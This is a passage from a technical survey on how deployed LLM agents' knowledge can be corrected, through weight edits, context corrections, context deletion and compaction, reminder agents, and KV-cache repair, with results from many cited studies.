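Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reaches the weights by training instead of by solving an equation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

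$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and columns, $B$ might have four columns and $A$ four rows. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, storing only $B$ and $A$ cut the file for one task from 350 GB to 35 MB. The team can subtract $BA$ later to recover $W_0$.

An operator who kept a copy of ROME's added matrix could subtract that too. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that even without a copy, an investigator can identify the edited layer and the kind of relation edited from the pattern the rank-one change leaves. So restoring the weights is fairly easy, but any memories the agent wrote in the meantime remain, as in Tallam's experiment.

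### The consequences of an edited fact

If the customer lives in Lyon, she lives in France, so a parcel sent to her from a British shop needs a customs form. If an edit changed only the city, the agent would address the parcel correctly but get the customs paperwork wrong.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models with questions that chain several facts together. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the chained questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions correctly. Prompting it to reason step by step raised that to 19.9%. After editing with MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the chained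 questions correctly.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, separated the consequences of an edit into six types. They counted only edits that had succeeded and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. Three weight-editing methods had average accuracies between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. Edits nearly always applied when a question used another name for the same subject. Models were much less accurate on an edit's logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for popular ones. This may be because a popular subject has more facts connected to it.

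In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in only 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. So when an edit fails to update a fact that follows from it, an operator can't assume the model will still give the old answer.

In the same tests, stating the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA. Zhong and colleagues also got better results without changing the weights. Their system keeps the edits in an external store, splits each question into smaller ones and checks each provisional answer against the store.

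These experiments used models that are now old, and Cohen and colleagues found that ROME worked better on larger models. Later work still treats the problem as unsolved. *ChainEdit* calls logical consequences the most challenging category and uses explicit logical rules to generate the further edits that a first edit requires. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) returned to GPT-J to study edits in different layers and redundant copies of an edit. It examined questions that need the edited fact first separately from those that need it second. The order could matter because a model may work out the subject of the second fact only after its computation has passed the edited layer. Augenstein lists the loss of rarely mentioned knowledge as another drawback of editing, and points out that deciding which knowledge to edit is a task in itself.

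### One order's status, changed in the weights

Even a perfect weight edit would suit some facts better than others. Li compared weight edits with a correction in the context on Llama-3.1-8B, using a fact that belongs to a single request. In the test, the agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". One order's status changes to "shipped", so the agent should now refuse to cancel it. Li first checked the ROME implementation on a standard example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

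| Method | Changes the decision? | Time per edit | Other pending orders wrongly changed | Unrelated decisions disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction appended to the context | Yes | 114 ms | None | None |
| Cached vectors of the status field overwritten | No, unless the model reasons step by step | 71 ms | None | None |
| ROME | Yes | 5.6 s, plus 11.6 s of one-time preparation | All | Half |
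| LoRA fine-tune | Yes | 3.1 s | All | Half |

(Overwriting the cached vectors fails because later entries in the cache still contain conclusions drawn from the old status.)

Both weight edits made the model correctly refuse to cancel the order that had shipped, but it also refused to cancel any other order, including those still pending. All customers share the same weights, so an edit can't set the status to "shipped" for one customer and "pending" for the next, as separate contexts can. Li concludes that weight edits suit lasting facts that are true for everyone.

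The result for LoRA depends on how the shop serves its adapters. Li's figure of total contamination applies when all requests go through the edited weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues note that a server can keep adapters separate from the main weights and choose one for each request, though this is somewhat slower. That would protect other customers' orders, but the edit could still affect unrelated decisions within the same request. The shop would also have to train an adapter every time a status changed.

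### When the weights and the text disagree

For the other orders in Li's test, the context gave the status as pending, but the edited weights still overrode it. In the prompt tests on LLaMA, by contrast, a single sentence often overrode the weights. Studies have long disagreed about whether models follow the context or the weights when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts one study in which models ignored a contradicting document about 47% of the time with another in which they followed it about 96% of the time.

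Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had been comparing different situations, and tested this idea on five models with 450 factual questions. Each question came with a statement that contradicted the true answer.

| Situation | What mainly decides the outcome, on this account | How often models followed the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees one document and a question | How coherent and assertive the document is | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 99.1%; GPT-5.5: 98.4% |
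| The model has already answered, and then sees the document | How often the fact appeared in training | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 85.1%; GPT-5.5: 84.0% |
| The question says which source to use | The instruction | Nearly 100% when told to use the document; 6% to 71%, depending on the model, when told to use its own knowledge |

The 47% and 96% figures both belong in the first row. In the study where models tended to keep their original answers, the researchers changed one name in a passage that otherwise still fitted those answers. The other study used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

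An agent in the middle of a task is usually in the second situation, since its context is full of its own earlier answers. Popular facts were harder to correct in that situation. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 53.8% for famous ones. The model's first answer was still in the conversation, so some of the resistance may have come from the text rather than the weights. But that was true for both obscure and famous subjects, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them. The delivery agent's model has probably never seen this customer in training, so if it keeps using Leeds, its own earlier messages are the more likely cause.

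When a model sees 50 or 100 passages that agree, it almost stops using its trained knowledge. Jeripity Venkata argues that this happens because the volume of evidence turns the framework's second situation back into the first. This makes the boundary between the two hard to draw before seeing the result.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give more reason for caution. In *Memory vs. Context?*, they tested 31 models, mainly with prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the capital. This is the first situation, where popularity should matter little, yet 17 of the 31 models gave the memorised answer clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries. In the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, frequency made no difference.

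Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in one model (the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 80). In Pythia-2.8B, putting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the context to 93%, from 29%. The same filler lowered this share in some newer models, by up to 38.8 points. Only a coherent passage supporting the false claim shifted this share in the same direction in all 31 models. A correction's success in one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will work after the harness rearranges the context.

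The kind of fact in dispute also matters. Augenstein's group found that facts which change over time were harder to override from the context than facts which never change, although the changing facts most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for stable facts about books and films. Frequent edits to those entries on Wikidata, a public database, mostly reflect tidying rather than changes in the world. Augenstein adds that sharp conflicts are rare in documents retrieved from real sources, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read.

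### Can an operator switch off the competition?

If some components of the model supply trained knowledge and others copy from the context, an operator might weaken one group. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reported "memory heads" and "context heads" among the attention heads in later layers. Removing heads of one type made the model rely more on the other source. The paper warned that these heads might also serve other functions, so removing them could damage unrelated abilities.

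*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found a less clean division, with both roles mixed in the same heads. As Fouilhé and colleagues describe its results, a head can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the effects of several interventions do not necessarily add up. This is the same interaction effect, here between two edits inside the model. A setting tuned on mild contradictions may also have the opposite of its intended effect on strong ones. Augenstein's group compared a wide range of methods for making models use their context, from prompting to interventions on internal components, and found that none was clearly best.

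### Familiar names help even without a conflict

Trained knowledge also affects how well a model reasons about text that it accepts. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the people, places, companies, dates and numbers with invented ones ten times, preserving the logic each time. In one document, for example, the dead and injured still had to add up to the number of casualties.

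All nine models tested did significantly worse on reasoning questions when the details that determined the answers were replaced with invented ones. The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that required inference. Some models also got worse at finding answers stated outright in the text.

When models failed on an invented document, they rarely gave the answer from the real one, so they don't seem to be skipping the reasoning and recalling a stored answer. Familiarity seems to help in some less direct way. An agent could therefore accept a corrected record in full and still handle it less accurately because the new names are unfamiliar. Tests that use famous people and cities may overstate the accuracy of an agent that works with private customers and small towns.

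### The same experience through weights or through retrieval

Agents also accumulate lessons about how to do their work, and a developer can either train these into the weights or let the agent look them up. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. The training data came from a "teacher", the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 with a store of lessons and images from its past attempts. Tu trained LoRA adapters for the same model on this data, some with the gist of the retrieved lessons included and some without. Tu also tested an adapter trained without the lessons, with the teacher's frozen store attached.

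Tu registered the main hypotheses before training anything. Each condition had 100 attempts.

| Comparison | Successes | Difference | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons and reasoning in the training data, against actions only | 26 v. 25 | +1 | Registered; no detectable effect |
| Retrieval, against lessons trained into a different adapter | 49 v. 26 | +23 | Registered; significant |
| Same adapter with and without retrieval | 49 v. 15 | +34 | Exploratory |
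| Retrieval with no adapter, against retrieval with one | 48 v. 49 | −1 | Registered after the results above but before these runs; no detectable difference |
| Same adapter with and without retrieval, harder task | 20 v. 14 | +6 | Registered; not significant |

The 34-point gain comes from the cleanest comparison, since the weights are identical, but that comparison was not one of the registered tests and it starts from the adapter with the lowest score. Tu later registered a prediction and then attached the store to the other three adapters, whose scores rose by 27 to 36 points. The benefit on the first task therefore doesn't depend on the choice of adapter.

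The +1 is much weaker evidence because, with 100 attempts per condition, the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the ten-point gain it was designed to find. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that training had put the lessons into the weights, but did not claim that training could not do so.

An exploratory look at the arm's first move suggests a reason for the gap. All four trained adapters shifted the first target by about the same average correction, while corrections with retrieval varied far more from one attempt to the next. Retrieval may have helped more because it supplied lessons suited to the situation at hand, while training captured what usually helps. But the retrieved lessons also came with pictures of the earlier attempts, while the lessons in the training data were text only. The adapters were also small and learned from only 992 successful rounds, and Tu leaves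 open whether more data would have closed the gap.

Other work suggests that whether the context or the weights are the better place to store information depends on the kind of information. Tu cites a 2026 study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, which found that procedures and facts about the current state worked better in the context, while lessons and the locations of things on the screen worked better in the weights. Tu found the opposite for lessons. The interface study's result for facts about the current state, such as a customer's address, agrees with Li's comparison.

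## Removing and adding text in a running agent's context

Harnesses regularly cut text from an agent's context, so a customer's address that an operator keeps there may be removed. The model has no other record of the conversation, so it must find any missing information again or do without it.

| Operation | Who usually performs it | What the model sees on its next call |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting old tool results | The harness or the model provider's server, by a fixed rule | Its earlier tool call, with a note in place of the result |
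| Deleting messages it no longer needs | The agent, using a deletion tool | A short stub, and any notes it took first |
| Compaction | The harness or server starts it; a model, usually the agent's own, writes the summary | The summary, sometimes followed by the latest turns word for word |
| Replacing a passage | An operator, through the harness | The new text, with no sign of the old |
| Inserting a reminder | The harness, or a second model that watches the agent | The same history plus one message, often for a single call |

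Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a server that deletes text by rule. Once a prompt exceeds a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, the server clears the oldest tool results and keeps the three most recent. The delivery agent would still see that it had looked up the customer, but not what it had found. The server edits only the copy that goes to the model, and the shop's own program keeps the full history, so an operator who searches that history for "Leeds" may find text that the model no longer receives. An agent with a memory tool gets a warning before the clearing so that it can save what it needs. A deletion from the context can therefore cause a new write to memory.

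Some models choose what to delete from their own context. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a passage, write a note about it, and then delete both the passage and the message that created the note. The notes stay in a separate notebook. On a test of research questions, the best of these models reached 52% accuracy, compared with about 5% for standard models. The training also covered searching and note-taking, so deletion alone doesn't explain the gain.

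Compaction can add things that were never in the history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The summariser may invent a plan in response, and the agent can't later distinguish it from an established fact. If a summary ends with "next: send the spare lid to Leeds", the agent can't tell whether the customer asked for this. The paper's remedy is to check each summary entry against the history while it is still available, and remove unsupported entries.

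On some models, replacing a passage also affects the reasoning that comes after it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, whether recent Claude models can reuse a block of reasoning from an earlier turn depends on the instructions, the tools and every message before that block. If the shop's program changes "Leeds" to "Lyon" in an early message, all the reasoning after it can become unusable. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, the server rejects a request that contains such reasoning unless the operator has agreed to drop it. This at least prevents the context from containing both old reasoning about Leeds and a message that says Lyon.

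### Deleting an agent's reasoning

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent still needs its earlier reasoning after acting on it. They stopped an agent partway through an office task, changed only the reasoning in its history, and let it continue. In a separate test, they removed the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk.

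| Test | Reasoning kept | Score | New reasoning produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through the task | All | 0.872 | 1,817 |
| | None | 0.815 | 7,491 |
| Which part matters | All | 0.872 | Not reported |
| | Only the latest | 0.872 | Not reported |
| | All except the latest | 0.760 | Not reported |
| | None | 0.675 | Not reported |
| After the code was on disk | All | 0.759 | 1,289 |
| | None | 0.759 | 3,222 |

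Keeping only the latest reasoning worked as well as keeping all of it, perhaps because the latest reasoning included the conclusions of earlier steps. Once the code was on disk, deleting the reasoning no longer affected the score, although the agent then produced two and a half times as much new reasoning. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, since removing everything gave a score of 0.815 in one test and 0.675 in another.

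Wang and colleagues also hid an error message that the agent had already seen. In all nine runs, the agent issued another command and got the same error. When the message stayed visible, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine.

They state a condition under which a deletion is harmless. Let $Z_t$ be the information that remains available at step $t$ and $W_t$ the reasoning to be deleted. Let $\pi_t$ give the probability of each action $a$ before the deletion and $\tilde\pi_t$ the probability after it. If

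$$\pi_t(a \mid Z_t, W_t) = \tilde\pi_t(a \mid Z_t)$$

for every history that the agent can reach, the deletion changes neither the distribution of its later actions nor that of its scores. So the effect of a deletion depends on whether another store already holds the content, and on whether the agent uses it there.

Data from ordinary runs fit this account. Wang and colleagues examined 265 points at which a harness might compress the history. At points where a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent later reworked, extended or replanned its reasoning 67.3% of the time, compared with 36.2% at the other points. When points within the same task were compared, the difference was 19.8 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of 1 to 37.

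Old reasoning can also hurt an agent's performance. When the researchers deleted all of it after every step, the average score on 80 tasks rose from 62.7 to 71.8, mostly because of gains on security and web tasks. Anthropic reported a 29% improvement on an internal test of search agents from context editing alone.

### Fetching deleted content again

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* measures what agents do about missing text. In this study, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, on 100 real software issues. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers varied four things:

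- what they deleted: reasoning, tool output, or both together with the tool call;
- whether they removed all of that content from randomly chosen turns, or random tokens from every turn;
- how much they removed, from 25% to 100%;
- whether they deleted it immediately, before the model had seen the tool output, or after a delay that left the last two turns intact.

This gave 42 configurations for each agent. With five runs per task in which nothing was deleted, the total came to 9,400 runs.

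Timing mattered most. The number of tasks solved fell significantly in 5 of 42 comparisons with the delay and in 19 of 42 without it. But the agents also did a lot of extra work that the number of tasks solved doesn't measure. The table shows results for Trae agent when the researchers deleted whole tool outputs after the delay. A re-fetch is a file read in which at least 80% of the lines had already appeared in an earlier read.

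| Share of tool outputs deleted | Tasks solved out of 100 | Change in median number of turns | Re-fetch rate relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 (average of five runs) | – | 1.0 |
| 25% | 74 | +3% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 72 | +19% | 2.1 |
| 75% | 70 | +36% | 2.9 |
| 100% | 70 | +73% | 4.6 |

When the researchers deleted both reasoning and tool output, the re-fetch rate rose to as much as 7.5 times normal with the delay and 10.6 times without it. Because they chose the deleted turns at random, the remaining outputs in each run served as a control group. Agents re-fetched deleted outputs 1.5 to 5 times as often as remaining ones. They re-fetched the remaining outputs at about the normal rate, so they were recovering specific missing content rather than becoming more forgetful in general.

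Deleting agents' reasoning from the context made them write more reasoning per turn, about twice as much when the deletion was delayed and five times as much when it was immediate. Immediately deleting most tool output roughly halved the reasoning per turn, while runs grew to as much as four times their normal length.

The effect of deleting text also depends on what is left in its place. When a random half of the tokens in Trae agent's tool output was deleted immediately, 67 of 100 runs got stuck repeating the same call. When half of its outputs were deleted whole and each was replaced with a note, only eight did. The traces suggest that the agent sometimes mistook the fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them.

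### Why success does not show that the content was unnecessary

Trae agent solved 70 tasks after losing every tool output older than two turns from its context. It was still using that content, since it kept rereading the files, and 29 of its runs reached the 200-turn limit. A lower limit might have made some of its successful runs fail.

The model's weights may also supply information missing from the context. Mini-SWE-agent solved 14 tasks without ever seeing a tool output. The fixes for these tasks are public, so the model may have memorised some of them, although the issue descriptions may sometimes have been enough to solve them.

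In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Liu (2026) tested the same idea by putting deleted content back. The agents had 24 turns to complete ten linked tasks in a simulated planning environment. Dropping the oldest turns to cut the context to a fifth of its size did not significantly change GPT-5.5's completion rate, which went from 80% to 85%, but it tripled the number of lookups, from 21 to 64 per run.

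With a DeepSeek model, Liu separated two kinds of lost information. The first was information the agent could look up again, such as which task depended on which. The second was information it had learned from its own failed attempts and couldn't get from any single query.

| Context | Tasks completed | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86% | 38.8 |
| Old turns dropped | 66% | 72.9 |
| Dropped, then facts it could look up restored | 80% | 35.8 |
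| Dropped, then lessons from failed attempts restored | 78% | 69.0 |

Restoring the facts the agent could look up removed the extra calls. Restoring the lessons helped it complete more tasks but barely reduced the calls. Deleting old turns thus made the agent spend time looking up facts again, and also made it complete fewer tasks because it lost lessons it couldn't look up. The same deletion method caused no surge in lookups in ALFWorld, where an agent can directly observe the relevant state again.

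Deleting text doesn't necessarily save money, because the provider charges full price, without the usual discount for cached text, for everything after the first change. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues estimated costs with that discount included, and deletion wasn't cheaper in any of the 42 delayed comparisons.

### Rules that exist only in the context

If a summary leaves out an instruction, an agent can't look it up again the way it can reopen a file. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) studies this with ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

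Although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule can rarely be recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A delivery agent's summary might similarly keep the customer's address but lose the instruction to ask before redirecting a parcel.

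Little of this showed up in task scores. Changing how early compaction happened had no measurable effect on performance for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to test. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where it was. This didn't improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of replicating research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A copy stored elsewhere helps only if the agent consults it at the right moment. The study doesn't show that lost rules cause cheating, because the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

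### Reminding an agent of what it has already seen

Information can also stop influencing an agent while it is still in the context. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this with a second model, a memory agent, that watches the task agent. At each step, the memory agent reads the task description and the last eight messages. It updates a bank of facts, requirements and past attempts, then either writes a short reminder or writes nothing. The harness adds any reminder to the task agent's next call only.

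This intervention changes only the acting agent's context, leaving its weights, tools and standing instructions the same. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records listed them as a regular member. The acting agent paid compensation based on the claim when it ran without the memory agent. When the memory agent was present, it reminded the acting agent to rely on the verified records.

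| Acting agent | Test | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench (customer service) | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders in every case, so when Sonnet was the acting agent, some of the gain may have come from the stronger model's judgement and not from restored information. A version with no memory bank, where Opus gave advice based on recent messages, scored 60.8% on τ²-Bench. With Opus in both roles, the gain on Terminal-Bench was two tasks out of 85.

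Wu and colleagues argue that the memory agent must choose when to give a reminder. Selective reminders scored 61.2%, while showing the acting agent the whole bank at every step scored 58.6% in the same set of comparisons. But a version that had to write a reminder at every step scored 61.5%. These results support choosing what to include in a reminder more clearly than they support withholding reminders at some steps.

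## Editing the KV cache after the text has changed

A reminder added at the end of the context leaves the existing KV cache valid, so the server only has to process the new message. When an operator changes an address near the beginning, the server normally discards and recomputes every cache entry from that point on. This is slow with 150,000 tokens of history, so researchers have tried to keep most of the old cache and repair only part of it. How well this works depends on what the old entries contain.

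### What correcting positions leaves behind

The old context consists of a prefix $P$, a passage $M$ that changes, and a suffix $S$ whose words stay the same. As in the earlier example of "Leeds" at token 500, the cache entries for $P$ remain valid, but those for $S$ are out of date from the second layer up because attention mixed the old passage into them.

If the new passage is longer or shorter than the old one, the suffix also moves. Many models record position by rotating each key through angles that grow with its place in the text, a method called rotary position embedding. If $\tilde{k}$ is a key before rotation and $R(p)$ the rotation for position $p$, the cache holds $k = R(p)\,\tilde{k}$. A server can move the key to position $p'$ by undoing one rotation and applying another:

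$$R(p')\,R(p)^{-1}k = R(p')\,\tilde{k}$$

The result is the old $\tilde{k}$ at a new position, still containing information from the old passage. Values carry no rotation, so they don't change.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchKV*, measured how much error this leaves. They compared old suffix entries with freshly computed ones in three models, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way. Values scored 0.68 to 0.75 close to the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the suffix. Keys scored 0.90 to 0.94 close to the edit, even after the position correction. Small differences can matter, even though the far entries look nearly right. On Llama-3.3-70B, reusing the whole old suffix scored 51 to 85 points lower on question answering than Yang and colleagues' partial repair.

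### Conclusions stored in the cache

Some suffix entries contain conclusions that the model drew from the old text. Li showed this with the order from the weight-editing comparison. The agent may cancel that order only while its status is "pending". Li ran prefill with the old status, changed the status to "shipped", and compared four versions of the cache. Each version's recovery is the share it produces of the shift from the old decision to the new one.

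| Version of the cache | Entries for the status | Entries after the status | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old | Old | 0 (by definition) |
| Field only | New | Old | −0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Full downstream | New | New | 1.0 |
| Clean prefill | New | New | 1 (by definition) |

The last two rows should match, because recomputing everything after a valid prefix is the same calculation as a clean prefill. The second row is the most informative, because the model still canceled even though the cache contained the correct status.

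According to Li, the tokens after the rule and the status attend to both during prefill. By the middle layers, the cache entries for some of these tokens already hold the conclusion that the agent should deny the request. Li calls these entries notes, and they tend to be at punctuation and other boundaries in the text. When the model makes the decision, it draws on the notes and hardly uses the status.

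Li tested whether the later entries instead hold plain copies of the status, which the model compares with the rule only at the end. The two prompts had the same status field, but Li changed one term in the rule to reverse the correct action. Copying the later entries from one prompt's cache to the other's carried over the whole decision, with recoveries of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models, while copying only the entries for the changed term carried over none of it. Copies of the status can't explain this result, because the status was the same in both prompts.

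This control alone doesn't exclude a copy of the changed rule term, but the timing of the conclusion makes that less likely. In prompts where the status alone didn't predict the right action, a simple classifier could read the conclusion from the later entries about a third of the way up the model, while the decision settled about three-quarters of the way up. Because a classifier can find information that the model never uses, Li also left the status alone and replaced the later entries with ones from a prompt with the opposite conclusion. The model followed the false conclusion over the status in its own cache, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02.

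Most of the effect came from a few entries. Copying the eight most influential entries recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random ones. On Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, tested on a different task, eight random entries recovered about half, so the effect was spread across more entries. Li also found a slight effect on Mistral from refreshing the status alone (0.137).

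The effect is weaker in lookups where the answer is nearly a copy of the field. In these cases, refreshing the field alone recovered between 0.25 and 0.63. An operator who overwrote the cached vectors for "Leeds" might therefore find that the agent gives the new city when asked but still leaves out the customs form, because an earlier passage had led it to treat the order as domestic.

These tests of the mechanism used models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and short synthetic policies, and some tests used only 12 or 18 prompts. Li tested ways of reusing cached text on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but larger models may store conclusions differently.

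### Reasoning and appended corrections

Refreshing only the field does work if the model reasons step by step before it decides. Each reasoning token attends to the whole cache, including the corrected field. Once the model has written the new status in its reasoning, the final decision can draw on those new cache entries as well as on the old notes. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of correct decisions from 0% to 100%. It also shifted some of the computation into the reasoning, which in one recorded case took 926 tokens after the edit, compared with 249 after a clean prefill. The edit's reliability varies between models.

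The alternative is to append a line with the new value near the end of the context. This leaves the old notes in place, but the model computes the new line's cache entries from the correct value and can attend to them directly when it makes the decision, with no reasoning needed. Codex does something similar when it appends a message about a changed working directory.

Li compared these methods on eight tasks with Qwen3-8B answering directly:

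| Method | Share of the prompt recomputed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Process everything again | 100% | 100% |
| Append a correction | 12.0% | 100% |
| Recompute the tokens whose vectors changed most | 14.5% | 13% |
| Overwrite the field's entries | 0.6% | 0% |

Restating the new value worked about as well as announcing that it overrides the old one. An instruction to disregard the earlier conclusion and evaluate again did worse, lowering the probability of the safe action to 0.81.

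Appending a correction leaves the earlier text unchanged, so a server can reuse the cache for all of it. In a test with many simultaneous requests, 98.5% of the context came from cache when Li appended the change, and 1% when Li wrote it into the original passage. Depending on the load, the 90th-percentile wait for a first token was 22 to 55 seconds with the rewritten passage and 86 milliseconds to about a second with the appended change.

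Li also changed one field back and forth over 28 turns, appending a correction each time and never recomputing the old entries. The models' output scores stayed close to those from a full recomputation of the same text, and the gap didn't grow. Their choices matched those from full recomputation in 79% to 99% of cases. But even with a fully recomputed cache, the models were right only 52% to 82% of the time, so the result is better evidence that errors don't accumulate than that the agent would act correctly.

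### When the model repeats the old fact anyway

Appended corrections do much worse when the model has to work out what they affect. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 6,000-token texts containing one outdated fact, along with a sentence stating the current fact. The questions required combining two facts. Shepard kept only questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one.

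The model used the correction about a third of the time and usually gave the outdated answer otherwise. The results were almost the same whether Shepard pasted the correction as text or inserted its vectors into a saved cache. In the pasted version, the model processed the outdated text and the correction together from scratch, so every cache entry was up to date and the failure came from the conflict between the two statements. An operator who leaves "Leeds" in the context and adds "Lyon" could have the same problem even after recomputing the whole cache.

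Adding updates about other facts made the model less likely to use the relevant update. With 512 updates, it used the relevant one 9% of the time when Shepard pasted them all, and 23.5% of the time when a search system selected the most relevant. Filler text of the same length that didn't revise any facts reduced the rate much less.

Wording mattered more than the delivery method. A correction that named the question it answered succeeded in about 93% of cases, compared with 11% for a labelled value that didn't mention the question. Li's appended line named the field the rule depended on, which may be one reason it worked so well. But when Shepard named the question and supplied a false answer, the model adopted that answer in 88% of cases. Anyone who can write such updates can largely control the agent's answer, so an operator who uses this wording also has to restrict who can do so.

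Shepard also tested rebuilding the cache instead of editing it. These tests used cartridges, which are small caches trained to imitate the much larger cache of a long text. Shepard started with one patient's records, added another patient's at each of 13 rebuilds, and then asked 280 questions about all of them.

| How Shepard maintained the cartridge | Final accuracy | Cost of the last rebuild, relative to training afresh |
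|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 35.0% | None |
| Trained on the new records only | 37.5% | About one-fifteenth |
| New records plus half of the older training data | 51.8% | About half |
| New records plus all of the older training data | 52.5% | About 6% more |
| Trained afresh on everything | 46.4% | 1 |

The updates that used the least compute did not measurably improve on never updating, because the cartridge lost old material as it gained new. The test could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, so the two best methods' lead over fresh training may be due to chance. Shepard ran the main tests on one model. Wording had the same effect in a smaller check on Qwen3-8B, where overall success rates were higher.

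### Recomputing part of the suffix

If the old text must be removed, the server can replace it and recompute only some of the tokens that follow. *Contiguity, Not Importance* (Mao, Mackey and Lin, 2026) compared several rules for choosing those tokens, all with the same recomputation budget. Each context of about 5,000 tokens contained a record that gave a subject an alias, followed directly by a table with a value for each alias. The edit changed the alias, but the correct answer was in the table, whose text stayed the same.

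Every rule refreshed the edited words and 32 later tokens. Mao and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the new answer to the old one, a margin $m$, and reported

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{repaired}} - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{stale}}}$$

| How the rule chose the 32 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after the edit | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
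| Most attention from the question | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Largest change in the cached vectors | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| At random | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Largest effect when replaced with clean vectors | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The last row shows why importance is a poor guide to which tokens to recompute. Copying eight tokens' vectors from a clean cache recovered 0.92 to 0.97, but recomputing the same eight tokens inside the stale cache recovered only 0.01 to 0.21. A recomputed token still attends to its neighbours, so it takes in the old information again if they are stale. Recomputing a continuous window avoids this because each token can attend to the refreshed ones before it.

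This also limits what we can conclude from Li's finding that eight entries account for most of a decision. Li copied those entries from a clean cache, and a server with a clean cache wouldn't need a repair. When Li recomputed selected tokens instead, about four tokens were enough for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, while the 4-billion-parameter version needed more than 64.

The window's success depended on the layout of the test. On Llama and Qwen, at most about 30 tokens separated the edit from the end of the table, so a 32-token window covered all of them and a 16-token window didn't. When Mao and colleagues moved the table 250 tokens away, recovery fell to between 0.01 and 0.09. Placing the window on the table raised recovery to about 0.90 on Qwen, but only to 0.43 on Llama and 0.64 on Mistral. This placement refreshed the table's tokens but left most of the text between the edit and the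 table stale.

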